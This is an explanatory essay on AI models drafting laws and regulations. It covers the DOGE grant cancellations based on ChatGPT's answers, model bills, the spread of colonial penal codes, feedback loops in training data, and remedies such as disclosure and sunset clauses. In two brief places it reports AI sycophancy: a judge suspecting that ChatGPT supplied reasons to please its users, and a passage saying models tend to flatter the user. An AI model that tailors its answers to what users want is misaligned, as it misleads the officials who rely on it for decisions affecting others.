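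People at DOGE chose to cut DEI, but their prompt did not define it. What counts as DEI is a contested value judgment, and ChatGPT's answer determined which scholars lost their funding. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what its users wanted and supplied reasons to please them.

Review did not correct the model. The government could not name any grant on which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept the funding. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, and DOGE refused. When lawyers questioned Fox, he defended cancelling the funding for a film about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust by calling the film "inherently related to DEI". He may have believed this, but there is no way to know whether he would have picked out the film without ChatGPT.

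The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She considered the government's argument absurd, noting that lawyers caught filing briefs with invented citations could have blamed the chatbot too, but most had accepted their punishment.

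Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the regulatory policy group Governing for Impact, argues in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) that the case should teach agencies to treat models as tools and to use them only where accountable officials can check the results. He also points out that the exchange with ChatGPT gave the plaintiffs unusually direct evidence of discrimination. But treating a model's words as the government's own could also help an agency, because a court might then accept a sound explanation from the model that no official had thought of.

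The ruling's legal grounds would rarely apply to a regulation. McMahon held that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority over the grants. A pipeline rule seldom raises the first two issues, and the Transportation Department clearly has authority to write one. The duty of reasoned decision-making would matter most. In July 2025, McMahon found that the plaintiffs were likely to win under the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her final ruling did not decide that claim, because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and the Supreme Court's emergency orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants.

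The government appealed on 6 July 2026. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, so the appeals court's decision will matter more.

### Can anyone challenge AI drafting they cannot see?

The letters cancelling the grants did not mention ChatGPT. McDonald, whose name DOGE put on them, testified that he did not know anyone had used it. The government first handed over only 23 documents from the agency. McMahon then ordered it to open DOGE's files and let the plaintiffs question the staff, and by January 2026 it had produced about 3,700 documents.

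People who challenge a regulation rarely get this much. The court normally works from a record that the agency compiles. Judges also assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence otherwise, which is called the presumption of regularity.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that these rules make AI drafting almost impossible to challenge. The abstract of her article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). A challenger would have to know which regulations a model had drafted, but agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and AI-written text can pass for a person's. Dooling accepts that AI and other outside helpers have legitimate uses in rulemaking but thinks people should make the policy decisions. She notes that the public never knew which staff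 members or outside interests wrote a rule but could reasonably assume that the agency was in control. The use of contractors weakened that assumption, and in her view AI destroys it.

Challengers can attack a bad rule without knowing who wrote it, because a false citation, an ignored study or a missing alternative is a defect whoever is responsible. Knowing that a machine drafted the rule matters when the published reasons are good but nobody at the agency weighed the choice. Courts are therefore likely to catch errors in AI-drafted rules much more often than value choices that no official considered.

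The Notice & Comment blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation describes an extreme version of AI rulemaking, in which a model picks the subject, chooses the rule, justifies it and rebuts public comments, and a person merely approves the result. Jones and Ünel warn in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, a post in the blog's series on AI, that faster rulemaking may be less transparent. Disclosure rules could give challengers the information they lack, and some groups are suing to get it.

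In July 2025, Student Defense, an advocacy group for students, asked the U.S. Department of Education for its contracts, policies, training materials and internal messages on the use of AI at every stage of rulemaking. The department produced nothing, so the group sued in October (*National Student Legal Defense Network v. U.S. Department of Education*, 2025). The suit seeks documents and does not challenge any regulation, though the documents could show which rules to challenge.

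No court is known to have struck down a regulation because a model drafted it or wrote its reasons. That is weak evidence that such rules are sound, since the practice is new, lawsuits take years and challengers may not know which rules to examine. Challengers usually have six years to sue over a federal regulation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that this period starts when the rule first injures the person suing.

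A successful challenge to a regulation may soon protect only the people who bring it, though. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may set aside a regulation for everyone. If the Court rules that they may not, a family living near a pipeline could prove that nobody had reasons for the leak limit and win protection for itself, but the limit would stay in force along the rest of the line.

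## Does AI drafting spread the same choices from one place to another?

A value choice that enters one city's law unnoticed affects only that city unless others adopt it. Legislators copied each other's laws long before chatbots existed, so AI drafting adds to the problem only if it spreads choices further than ordinary copying does or makes them harder to notice.

### How legislators already copy

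Ramiro Rosário, who had ChatGPT write the Porto Alegre water-meter law, told the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo that councillors commonly find a similar law from another city and copy its wording. In the interview, which Global Voices quotes, he said ChatGPT does much the same thing by drawing on laws that are already online.

In the US states, much of the copied text comes from model bills, which are texts written for many legislatures to copy, often by interest groups. In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation that used software to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress. It found at least 10,000 bills, introduced over eight years, that were almost entirely copied. These were only about 1 percent of the total, but more than 2,100 of them became law. The real number of copied bills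 must be higher, because the software looked for identical wording and missed bills that rephrased a model bill's ideas.

One of these model bills, the Asbestos Transparency Act, came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an industry-supported group that brings legislators and companies together. Since 2012, legislators have introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 states have passed it. It makes people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, seek money from a victims' trust before they can sue a company. That can take months, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Supporters say the bill spares companies from paying for harm they did not cause. The bill settles a contested value judgment about who should bear the delay, which readers could not tell from its title.

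Of the more than 50 sponsors the reporters interviewed, 20 either did not know where their bills came from or claimed to have written at least part of the text. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, was stunned to learn that he had sponsored 72 copied bills. Legislators there recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's wording and its author. The state's nonpartisan drafting office also often copies from model bills, according to its director, though the legislator decides whether to use the result.

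Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist who has studied ALEC, found that less experienced lawmakers are more likely to copy. He told the reporters that these lawmakers may know they are pro-business but not how to turn that into a bill, and groups like ALEC help them do it. He thinks ALEC succeeds because it also befriends legislators when they are first elected and meets them every year, which progressive groups have not managed to do. A chatbot can also help a new legislator write a bill, even one who has never been to a conference.

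### The Indian Penal Code's clause on same-sex acts

Copied choices can last a long time. In 1837 Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British politician and historian, finished a draft criminal code for India. One clause punished "unnatural" sexual acts done with consent, and another set heavier penalties for those done without it. Macaulay wanted as little public discussion of these clauses as possible, because he thought discussion would do more harm to morals than precise drafting would do good.

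By the time the code was enacted in 1860, a single clause, Section 377, had replaced both. It punished anyone who "voluntarily has carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life in prison, whether or not the other person had agreed. As a result, a man who raped another man committed the same offence as two men who had consensual sex, and the law had no separate offence for a man's sexual abuse of a boy. The reasons for the change remain unclear, according to Human Rights Watch's *This Alien Legacy* (2008).

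Colonial officials then copied the code from place to place. The Straits Settlements, which included Singapore, adopted almost the same text in 1871, and administrators applied the code in Kenya, Uganda and other African colonies between 1897 and 1902. Sudan's version of 1899 brought back the distinction based on consent. Queensland's code, drafted the same year, instead explicitly punished both partners, as well as attempts. Northern Nigeria's chief justice chose the Queensland code as his model, and much of British Africa later followed. A legal historian quoted by Human Rights Watch attributes this to the "personal views and prejudices" of colonial officials, not to local custom.

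The official's choice of which code to use as a model still mattered a century later. O'Mahoney (2021) points out in *The Criminalization of Homosexuality in Colonial History* that in 2021 Ghana, whose code came from a different source, had a sentence of three years, while other former British colonies in Africa had 7, 10 or 14 years or life.

Human Rights Watch lists 39 countries and territories that inherited versions of the British law. Mauritius is a doubtful case, because its clause dated from 1838, before the Indian code took effect. The table, based mainly on Human Dignity Trust's *A History of Criminalisation*, shows what happened in the other 38.

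| What happened to the law | Where |
|---|---|
| The legislature repealed or narrowed it | New Zealand (1986), Hong Kong (1991), Australia (state by state, ending with Tasmania in 1997), Marshall Islands (2005), Lesotho (2012), Nauru and Seychelles (2016), Bhutan (2021), Singapore (2022) |
| A court struck it down | Fiji (2005), India (2018), Botswana (2019) |
| The legislature extended it to women | Malaysia (1989), Solomon Islands (1990), Sri Lanka (1995), Gambia and Zambia (2005), Malawi (2011) |
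| The government made it harsher or added a harsher law | Uganda (1990 and 2023), Sudan (1991), Brunei (2019) |
| A court upheld it | Kenya (2019) |
| Same-sex acts apparently remain a crime | Bangladesh, Eswatini, Ghana, Kiribati, Maldives, Myanmar, Nigeria, Pakistan, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Tanzania, Tonga, Tuvalu, Zimbabwe |

Twelve of the 38 have got rid of the law, and at least as many governments widened or toughened it as repealed it. Removing it could take years. A Delhi court ended the ban on consensual acts in 2009, India's Supreme Court restored it in 2013, and a repeal bill lost by 71 votes to 24 before the Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2018. Botswana took more than six years after its first court ruling to delete the provisions from its statutes, according to ILGA World's *Pride Month* (2026).

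People also came to defend the clause as their own. In 2003, India's Home Ministry told a court that the clause reflected the values of Indian society at the time, although British officials had imposed it. In 2007, a petition to Singapore's prime minister defended a related British provision from 1938 as a reflection of what most of society felt. That may have been true by 2007, but the provision had been in force for almost 70 years and may have helped shape those feelings.

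### What the comparison of former colonies shows

In *British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality* (2014), Han and O'Mahoney compared 185 countries using data up to 2010. Almost 70 percent of the countries with a legal system of British origin criminalized same-sex acts, compared with 24 percent of the others. The gap grew when the researchers accounted for religion, wealth, inequality, democracy and other differences. For an otherwise average country, a British legal origin raised the predicted probability of having such a law from 4 percent to almost 80 percent.

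Han and O'Mahoney also tested a common claim that British rule made the laws harder to repeal. On average, former British colonies took about 75 years after independence to decriminalize, former French colonies 29 and former Spanish colonies 94. Counted from 1945 instead, the British and Spanish averages were 48 and 47 years. They concluded that the laws were about equally hard to remove whichever empire had ruled.

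The second finding is weaker than the first because the averages leave out every country that had not yet decriminalized, and former British colonies were the largest group among those countries. A colony that became independent in 1960 and decriminalized by 2010 took at most 50 years, so the 75-year average must depend heavily on countries that became independent much earlier. Survival analysis, which researchers used to study US repeals, would have included the countries that had not yet decriminalized.

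The first finding is a strong correlation but weaker evidence of copying. Britain did not pick its colonies at random, though the study argues that it is unlikely to have picked places already inclined to pass such laws. A bigger problem is that the clause arrived with British courts, police and churches. England punished sex between men until 1967, so a colony that never received the Indian code would probably have got the offence another way, as the Caribbean colonies did. The study therefore measures the effect of British rule as a whole. Differences between the codes, such as Ghana's shorter sentence, are better evidence that the wording itself mattered.

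The data also cover only the laws on the books. Han said in the University of Hong Kong's *Queen and Empire* that colonial governors had discretion over how to interpret the law and often would not enforce it.

This case differs from AI drafting because colonial officials meant to punish these acts and imposed the code on people who had no vote, whereas a council can refuse an AI-drafted bill. The closest parallel is the loss of the distinction based on consent. Someone changed a draft for reasons that are no longer known, and the change reached most of the colonies because later officials started from that text.

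### Is a language model worse than a lobbyist?

Legal experts told NPR that lawmakers often adopt lobbyists' drafts with few or no changes. An AI draft may therefore replace a lobbyist's bill as often as it replaces one the legislator would have thought through.

A lobbyist will shape the clauses that affect their interests. A language model has no stake in asbestos claims, so the provisions it adds are more likely to be commonplace than self-serving. This is AI's clearest advantage, except in laws on AI itself, where the company that trained the model does have a stake. Lobbyists can also use AI to write their bills. But a lobbyist's known interest serves as a warning. Murt said he would reconsider two of his 72 bills after the reporters told him more about them, including one that protected a company from asbestos claims. A 30-day deadline from a chatbot doesn't raise the same suspicion.

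The reporters could identify thousands of copied bills because they had the originals. An AI draft has no original, and its wording changes from one request to the next, so their software would probably find nothing. Sponsors who use a chatbot at least know that they did, while many sponsors of model bills didn't know their bills were copied. A saved conversation also shows what the sponsor asked for and what the model added, as it did in Porto Alegre, but everyone else depends on the sponsor to disclose it.

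The biggest disadvantage of AI drafting compared with model bills is how many places it can reach at once. A model bill spreads only where somebody promotes it. When a company wanted protection from asbestos claims, a lobbyist found a sponsor in Michigan, Joe Haveman, who told reporters, "They had to do this in all 50 states." Every council can use the same chatbot, even on subjects like stolen water meters that no lobby would pay to promote. Even a slight tendency to suggest one deadline could therefore affect more laws than the most successful model bill, though most of those laws would matter less. The chatbot's maker could change that tendency for all users with one update, while ALEC can't withdraw a bill from every legislature that has a copy. But the update would not change laws already passed.

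The last difference is that an AI draft varies with the prompt. The sponsor of a model bill usually gets a finished text, whereas a chatbot user can ask for a version that favors tenants, names the right city department or offers three alternative penalties. This helps a sponsor who has a view. But models often give similar answers on points the prompt leaves open, so two cities could pass bills that make the same choice but have almost no sentences in common, which would be much harder to spot than two identical bills.

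Law professor Cary Coglianese told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking. That is plausible for a new legislator who would otherwise have introduced ALEC's bill without reading it, but less so for a city clerk who would have phoned three neighboring cities and learned why their deadlines differ. Nobody seems to have measured which of these practices AI drafting replaces more often.

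### Could AI-written laws train the next model?

Some of the published laws that language models learn from now contain AI-written provisions. This creates a possible loop:

1. A model drafts an ordinance with a 30-day deadline.
2. A city passes it and publishes it online.
3. An AI company collects the text to train a new model.
4. The new model has seen 30 days more often, so it writes 30 days more often.

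AI drafting reduces variety if the model uses common choices more often than existing laws do. Suppose that 40 percent of existing deposit laws use 30 days, and that AI later drafts a quarter of all deposit laws. If the model uses 30 days in 40 percent of its drafts, the overall share stays at 40 percent. If it uses 30 days in 80 percent of them, the share rises to 50 percent (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80), and the next model trains on laws with that higher share.

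Laws are a tiny part of the text that models train on, so a few hundred ordinances would make little difference on a subject with thousands of older laws. The same number could matter more on a new subject. Arizona's definition of a deepfake, for example, was written when there were few others for models to learn from.

Human copying can create the same kind of loop. Each British colony improved the newest version of the code, and the result was "then used as the latest model for an enactment elsewhere", in the words of a legal historian quoted by Human Rights Watch. Britain even modelled the penalty in its own 1861 law on the Indian one. But officials knew which code they were copying, while a councillor using a chatbot cannot tell whether a deadline came from a person or an earlier model.

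*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader version of the loop, in which AI models learn people's beliefs, repeat them and learn them again. It begins with a mathematical model in which each person estimates an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations and from an AI that pools everybody's estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it already contains their own views, so they count those views twice. The AI then learns from their growing confidence.

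If *n* people each give the AI's view a weight *a*, and the AI gives each person's view a weight *b*, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer when *n* × *a* × *b* is above 1. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1, though people may give the AI less weight as the group grows. Councils could still double count when they set a deposit deadline, even though it has no right answer. A council that finds a 30-day deadline in 200 other cities might take it as the judgment of 200 councils, even if most of them got the number from the same model.

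The researchers then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions from an online debate forum. In each round, they consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions, and then revised their views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the opinions ended up near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from outside the group. The simulation shows that the loop is possible, but not that real people would behave this way.

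The third test used 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. It fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and are not certain what caused the drops. The messages also show which ideas people brought up, not necessarily what they believed.

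No one seems to have shown this loop for statutes. One test would be to record the deadlines, penalties and burdens of proof in laws on the same subject from before and after 2023, and check whether they converged faster where drafters use AI. Researchers would have to compare the choices in the laws instead of matching their wording, and find out which drafters had used AI, which few legislators disclose.

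## What could keep these value choices open to change?

AI might make law easier to change, because a model that drafts a law in seconds can redraft it just as fast. Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier make this case in Schneier on Security. A party that has just won power usually rushes to change as much policy as it can, and AI could help it revise the law wholesale. They think this could make policy more responsive to voters, or make politics less stable. If revision became that easy, lawmakers would change a 30-day deadline that nobody chose as soon as someone objected to it.

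Human lawmakers make mistakes and write prejudice into laws too, so law professor Cary Coglianese has a point when he says he thinks AI could reduce both. Sanders and Schneier cite a four-word slip in the Affordable Care Act that in 2015 nearly brought down the law and ended health coverage for more than 7 million Americans.

### Is drafting what holds up a new law?

The slip in the Affordable Care Act also shows that a law can go unrepaired even when the repair is easy to draft. Congress could have fixed it with one sentence that any aide could have written. But the majority in 2015 wanted to get rid of the law, so no repair passed, and the Supreme Court excused the mistake.

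Sanders and Schneier accept in a later essay, Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law*, that drafting is rarely the bottleneck for a new law. People still have to amend the text, bargain over it and agree on it. In Porto Alegre, ChatGPT wrote the water-meter bill in 15 seconds, according to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*. The council and the mayor then took 169 days to make it law, although it was uncontested.

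Making laws easier to draft doesn't stop people from blocking a change. In the pivotal-politics model, the legislator at 35 refuses to move a law from 42 to 50 because she dislikes the result, however well someone writes the bill. AI could help a little if it made deals easier to put together. An aide could ask it for twenty packages that each pair more protection for tenants with something she wants, and one of them might win her vote.

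Sanders and Schneier think AI's more important ability is to write more complex law, with separate rules for dozens or even thousands of special cases. A commenter on their essay, who signs as Felix, objects that this adds nothing. If the model applies the legislator's principle correctly to each case, a law that simply stated the principle would do the same job. If it applies the principle badly, the rules will be bad. But the principle may not settle the case. "Landlords must return deposits promptly" does not determine what happens when the tenant has died or the flat has burned down. A model that writes rules for a thousand such cases would make many value choices, and a later legislature would have to find them before it could change them.

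AI also makes new laws easier to draft. Suppose a council passes 20 ordinances a year and properly reconsiders five old ones. If AI doubled both figures, the number of ordinances that nobody had reconsidered would grow by 30 a year instead of 15.

### Would regulations be easier to change?

The optimists have a stronger case with regulations. One agency writes the rule, explains it, answers the comments and adopts it, so writing makes up more of the work. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarizes a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that an economically significant US rule took about two and a half years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency.

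If drafting takes eight of those 30 months and AI cuts that to one, the rule would still take 23 months. Saving seven months is a real gain, but the agency would spend the other 22 on research, review, comments and arguments with the rule's opponents.

Many scholars blame the delay on "ossification", meaning that court review, White House review and required analyses have made rulemaking so laborious that agencies struggle to do it. If they are right, AI could help a lot, because much of the labor consists of producing documents. The evidence is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) tested the idea on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), which covers the period since 1983, reported no sign that procedures systematically hamper agencies. The Regulatory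 Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes two studies with similar findings. In one, nine of ten agencies finished their rules in under two years on average. In the other, party politics affected the pace of rulemaking in US states but procedures did not.

*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply from the GW Regulatory Studies Center to a related study by the same researchers, objects that they looked at the wrong years. It argues that courts began to review agencies seriously in 1906, so the study should have compared rules from before and after that date. That comparison is hard to make because few rules from the 1890s resemble a modern limit on air pollution. Studies of finished rules also miss the ones that agencies never start. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that the agency responsible for car safety has effectively given up on rulemaking unless a statute requires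 it, and relies instead on its power to recall defective vehicles. Agencies also have less reason to try temporary or flexible rules if every later adjustment needs another costly procedure. Cheaper drafting could help most with these small revisions.

Elizabeth Skerry of Public Citizen disagrees, arguing in *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026) that the biggest obstacle for agencies is corporate and political opposition to finishing rules. Her organization opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, so it has a reason to play down the benefits, but Sanders and Schneier make a similar point about statutes. If politics sets the pace, AI will mostly help an administration that already wants to change the rules, as DOGE did.

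Ohio, the longest-running example, began using AI to revise its administrative law in 2020. Jon Husted, then its lieutenant governor, claims that the program removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. The program shows that a determined government can cut text quickly, but whether the words were unnecessary is partly a value judgment that can't be settled by counting them.

A redraft can also introduce new value choices. If a council pastes its deposit law into a chatbot and asks it to change 30 days to 20, the chatbot may also change "proves" to "shows". Changing the number by hand is safer.

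### What if the law revises itself?

The planned Emirati system goes further than making redrafting easier, because the AI would "regularly suggest updates" to the law. But these updates could change the text without changing the values behind it.

Suppose a system sets the deposit deadline each year by minimizing the total cost to landlords and tenants. A tenant loses $2 for every day of waiting. A landlord's costs are $1,800 divided by the number of days, because a longer deadline means less need to hurry the inspection. If *d* is the deadline and *w* is how many times a tenant's dollar counts compared with a landlord's, the total is 2*wd* + 1,800/*d*, which is lowest when *d* is the square root of 1,800/(2*w*). If rents rise and waiting costs a tenant $4.50 a day, 4.5 replaces 2 in the formula.

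| | Waiting costs $2 a day | Waiting costs $4.50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant's dollar counts the same as a landlord's | 30 days | 20 days |
| A tenant's dollar counts four times as much, because tenants are poorer | 15 days | 10 days |

As rents change, the system moves the deadline from 30 days to 20 without a new vote, so the law looks responsive. But data about rents can't move it from the top row to the bottom one, because the row depends on how much a tenant's dollar counts. Someone has to decide that, and if nobody does, the choice will have been left to the system's designers or the model.

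The US poverty line already works this way. The government updates it every year, but since 1969 has adjusted it only for changes in consumer prices.

Legislators who see only the yearly suggestions may come to think of the deadline as a technical matter. The values could also change by accident. If the company behind the model released a new version that gave more weight to tenants' interests, the deadline might drop to 15 days even though neither rents nor voters' views had changed. A legislature could prevent both problems by writing the weight into the statute and voting on it, though many value choices are harder to express as a number than this one.

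### Disclosure and records

According to McQue, no regulation restricts AI's role in lawmaking or requires a human drafter. The simplest remedy is to require legislators to disclose their use of AI. Sanders and Schneier approve of how Rosário used ChatGPT but think he should have told the council before the vote. The Associated Press story in The Independent also mentions a call for watermarks on bills written by ChatGPT.

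A "Drafted with AI" label is easy to add but gives a reviewer little information, since it could mean that a model corrected the punctuation or that it chose the penalty. As more offices use chatbots, the label would end up on most bills and readers would stop noticing it. In experiments on AI writing assistants, neither a disclaimer nor awareness of the assistant's bias did much to protect people from it.

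Labeling bills as AI-drafted can also do harm. If Rosário was right that disclosure would have kept his bill from a vote, theft victims would have gone without a popular protection because a chatbot drafted it. A disclosure rule with this effect will also lead legislators to hide their use of chatbots.

Attaching the prompt and the model's first draft to the bill would be more useful. Anyone could then compare the two and list what the sponsor never asked for, as readers can now do with the document from the Porto Alegre City Council. The councillors did not have that comparison when they voted. Attaching these records takes almost no effort when one person writes one prompt, but it is harder when an aide exchanges 200 messages with a model over three days, or when a lobbyist sends a finished text and keeps the conversation private.

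US federal agencies now have some rules on keeping such material. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026) explains when a prompt or an AI draft counts as a federal record, which an agency must keep until an approved schedule allows it to be destroyed. This depends on what happens to the material afterwards, such as whether staff circulate it or rely on it to make a decision, so using AI does not create a record by itself.

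Suppose an official asks Gemini for a draft pipeline rule, and the draft allows one leak per thousand miles. Under the guidance, several things could happen to the evidence:

- If she never circulates the draft or relies on it, it is probably not a record, and she can delete it.
- If she pastes the draft into a shared document but leaves her prompt in Gemini, the draft becomes a record. The prompt probably does not, unless she saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official business.
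- Even if the prompt is a record, the agency might treat it as an "intermediary" one, meaning one that staff used to create a later record. The agency may destroy these as soon as the later record exists.

Someone who sues over the leak limit five years later could therefore find the final rule and its preamble but nothing to show where the limit came from. The guidance also gives agencies a better option. They must document how they formulate their basic policies, so they could decide that the prompts behind a regulation are evidence worth preserving. The National Archives suggests something similar for staff who use AI to search for documents the public has requested, because the agency may later have to prove how it searched. But each agency decides for itself, and an agency in a hurry has little reason to keep evidence that challengers could use.

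Storing prompts costs little, and they can be useful evidence. In the ChatGPT grants case, the plaintiffs had the exact question that DOGE staff had typed, so they could show that DOGE had never defined DEI. Skerry suggests that existing law may already require disclosure, since agencies have to publish the technical studies behind a rule, including computer models. A court might treat a language model that drafts text differently from a model that forecasts pollution. If courts did apply the duty to language models, it would partly address Bridget Dooling's worry that AI drafting is almost impossible to detect.

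The Federal Records Act covers agencies, so the guidance does not bind Congress, the states or city councils.

### A list of choices for people to make

Disclosure shows where a provision came from, but someone still has to decide whether it is right. A more direct remedy is to list the value choices in a draft and put each one to someone with the authority to decide it.

Mauro Zamboni's division between AI that informs and legislators who judge offers a principle for keeping value choices open. In his abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he supports it by arguing that AI knows only the past, while legislation determines what the law will be from now on. The warning is fair, though human drafters who copy from a neighboring city also rely on the past. Zamboni also applies his division to how governments implement and evaluate laws, where AI's proper role changes with the task. In the self-revising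 deposit law, AI could estimate what waiting costs a tenant, while legislators would decide how much weight to give a tenant's dollar.

Under Zamboni's division, AI finds the value choices in a bill and people make them. A draft merges these two jobs. Once a model has written "30 days", the sponsor sees a finished sentence and may not realize there was a decision to make. A list of the choices separates the jobs again by showing the sponsor what there is to decide.

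Roy Lee's exercise with 12 models is the best evidence that AI can find these value choices. Even the best single model missed four in ten of the topics the 12 raised collectively, so it is safer to ask several. A human drafter should also add to the list, because Lee's count leaves out any topic that all 12 missed.

The main drawback is time. If a sponsor spent five minutes on each of the 65 questions that Lee compiled, one modest law would take about five and a half hours. That may be reasonable for a law that could last 20 years, but the Transportation Department's general counsel expected to get a draft rule in 20 minutes. Regulations also raise harder questions that need more than five minutes each. Skerry's examples of value judgments include how much weight to give benefits that nobody can price, such as clean air, and whether the government should treat immigrants in a supportive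 or a punitive way.

The format of the list matters as much as its length. A busy sponsor who sees "Deadline: 30 days. Agree?" will usually agree. If the sheet instead leaves the number of days blank, the sponsor has to choose one before seeing the model's. This would not remove the model's influence, since people in the budget experiment still moved toward the chatbot's position after committing to their own. But if the sponsor wrote 14 days and the model had chosen 30, the difference would at least start a conversation. The sponsor could also write one sentence of reasons for every choice, including those that match the draft, because having to justify only disagreements would give staff a reason to agree with the AI tool.

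Nobody seems to have tested such a list on real legislators, and it could easily become another form to fill in. An aide could even have the chatbot answer the questions. Small councils would need help making the lists, but an association of cities could make them once for everyone. The League of Minnesota Cities, for instance, could publish the 20 questions that any ordinance on rental deposits has to answer. Members could still copy each other's ordinances, but they would know which choices they were copying.

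### Rival drafts

A council could also ask for several drafts and look at where they differ. If one draft has a 30-day deadline and another has 14, the council can see that the length of the deadline is a choice, which would not have been clear from either draft alone. Producing the drafts takes minutes, and a model can list the differences, though a lawyer should check that the list is complete.

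Comparing several drafts works well only if the drafts vary. If a model writes 30 days in 80 percent of its drafts, and each draft is independent, three drafts will all contain 30 about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) and ten drafts will all contain it about 11 percent of the time. Using different companies' models may help less than expected, because models often share common wordings. The differences Bruinsma and colleagues found between Grok and the other models were on migration, crime and gender, where a council would be alert anyway.

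Changing whom the model drafts for is probably more effective than changing the model. Models tend to flatter the user, which is normally a fault, but a council could use this tendency by asking for one deposit law on behalf of a tenants' union and another on behalf of a landlords' association. The two drafts would probably differ on who must prove damage, how large the penalty should be and who gets an unclaimed deposit. Those points belong on the list for the sponsor.

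Where both drafts agree, the council still can't tell whether the rule is a sensible consensus or a shared habit. Existing laws can help, because a drafter can report that other cities' deadlines run from 14 to 60 days, a fact that is easy to check. None of this is as strong a check as a real opponent. A landlords' association that writes its own bill knows its members' problems and will defend the bill in committee, while a model imitating the association will stop defending its position after one reply.

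### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Disclosure, lists and rival drafts depend on someone noticing a choice before the vote, but a sunset clause makes the legislature reconsider the whole law, including choices that every reviewer missed.

An expiration date also weakens legislative inertia. In the earlier pivotal-politics example, a bill that moved tenants' protection from 10 to 42 left the majority unable to get the 50 it wanted. If that law expired, protection would fall back to 10 unless Congress passed something new. The legislator at 35 prefers 50 to 10, so the majority could then get 50.

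The same threat gives extra power to whoever writes the renewal. If members could not amend the bill, its author could ask for almost 60, because the legislator at 35 would find that closer to her own view than 10. Romer and Rosenthal warned of this danger when they considered making government programs restart from zero. A sunset clause therefore works best where members can amend the renewal.

How often legislatures simply renew an expiring law matters a great deal here, and the best-known US cases point in different directions:

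- In 2001 the Patriot Act gave the government new surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times, narrowed one of them in 2015 after the public learned of mass collection of phone records, and let both lapse in 2020.
- Congress let the 1994 ban on some semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004.
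- The income tax cuts of 2001 were due to end after 2010. Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent.

These were famous laws with active supporters and opponents, so they are a poor guide to a clause on stolen water meters. A closer comparison may be the many small US tax breaks that used to expire every year or two. Congress had to act to keep them, but it usually renewed dozens in a single bill and had little reason to consider each one. Councils would probably treat batches of expiring ordinances the same way, especially if a chatbot could write the renewal bill and a favorable report in an afternoon.

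Expiry also creates problems for people who rely on the law. A landlord deciding whether to set up a deposit account wants to know that the rule will last, and a tenant may lose a right because the council ran out of time in December. Legislatures could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by attaching a review date to particular numbers. The deposit law itself would be permanent, but the council would have to vote on the 30 days again after three years, with the choices listed separately.

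### A constitutional ban in California

California Assembly member Maggy Krell proposed a much blunter remedy in December 2026. Her amendment to the state constitution would ban using AI to write laws and invalidate any law that broke the ban.

A constitutional amendment would be hard to adopt. Under *Article XVIII* of the California Constitution, the Legislature can propose one only with a two-thirds vote of the members of each house, which means 54 of 80 in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. The proposal then goes to the voters without the governor's signature, according to Legislative Intent Service's *Amending California's Constitution*.

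A ban has one clear advantage over the other remedies. It does not depend on anyone reading carefully, because a model cannot add an unnoticed deadline to a bill it did not help draft.

Ryan Calo's objection about precision raises a real difficulty, because the state would have to define what counts as using AI to write a law. Monique Priestley used AI only to find a statute to base her bill on, while Alexander Kolodin took a definition from ChatGPT. A lobbyist might draft a clause with a chatbot and email it to a legislator who doesn't know a chatbot was used. A narrow ban would miss most of these cases, and an aide could get around it by retyping the text. A broad ban could cover the use of a search engine that summarizes its results with AI.

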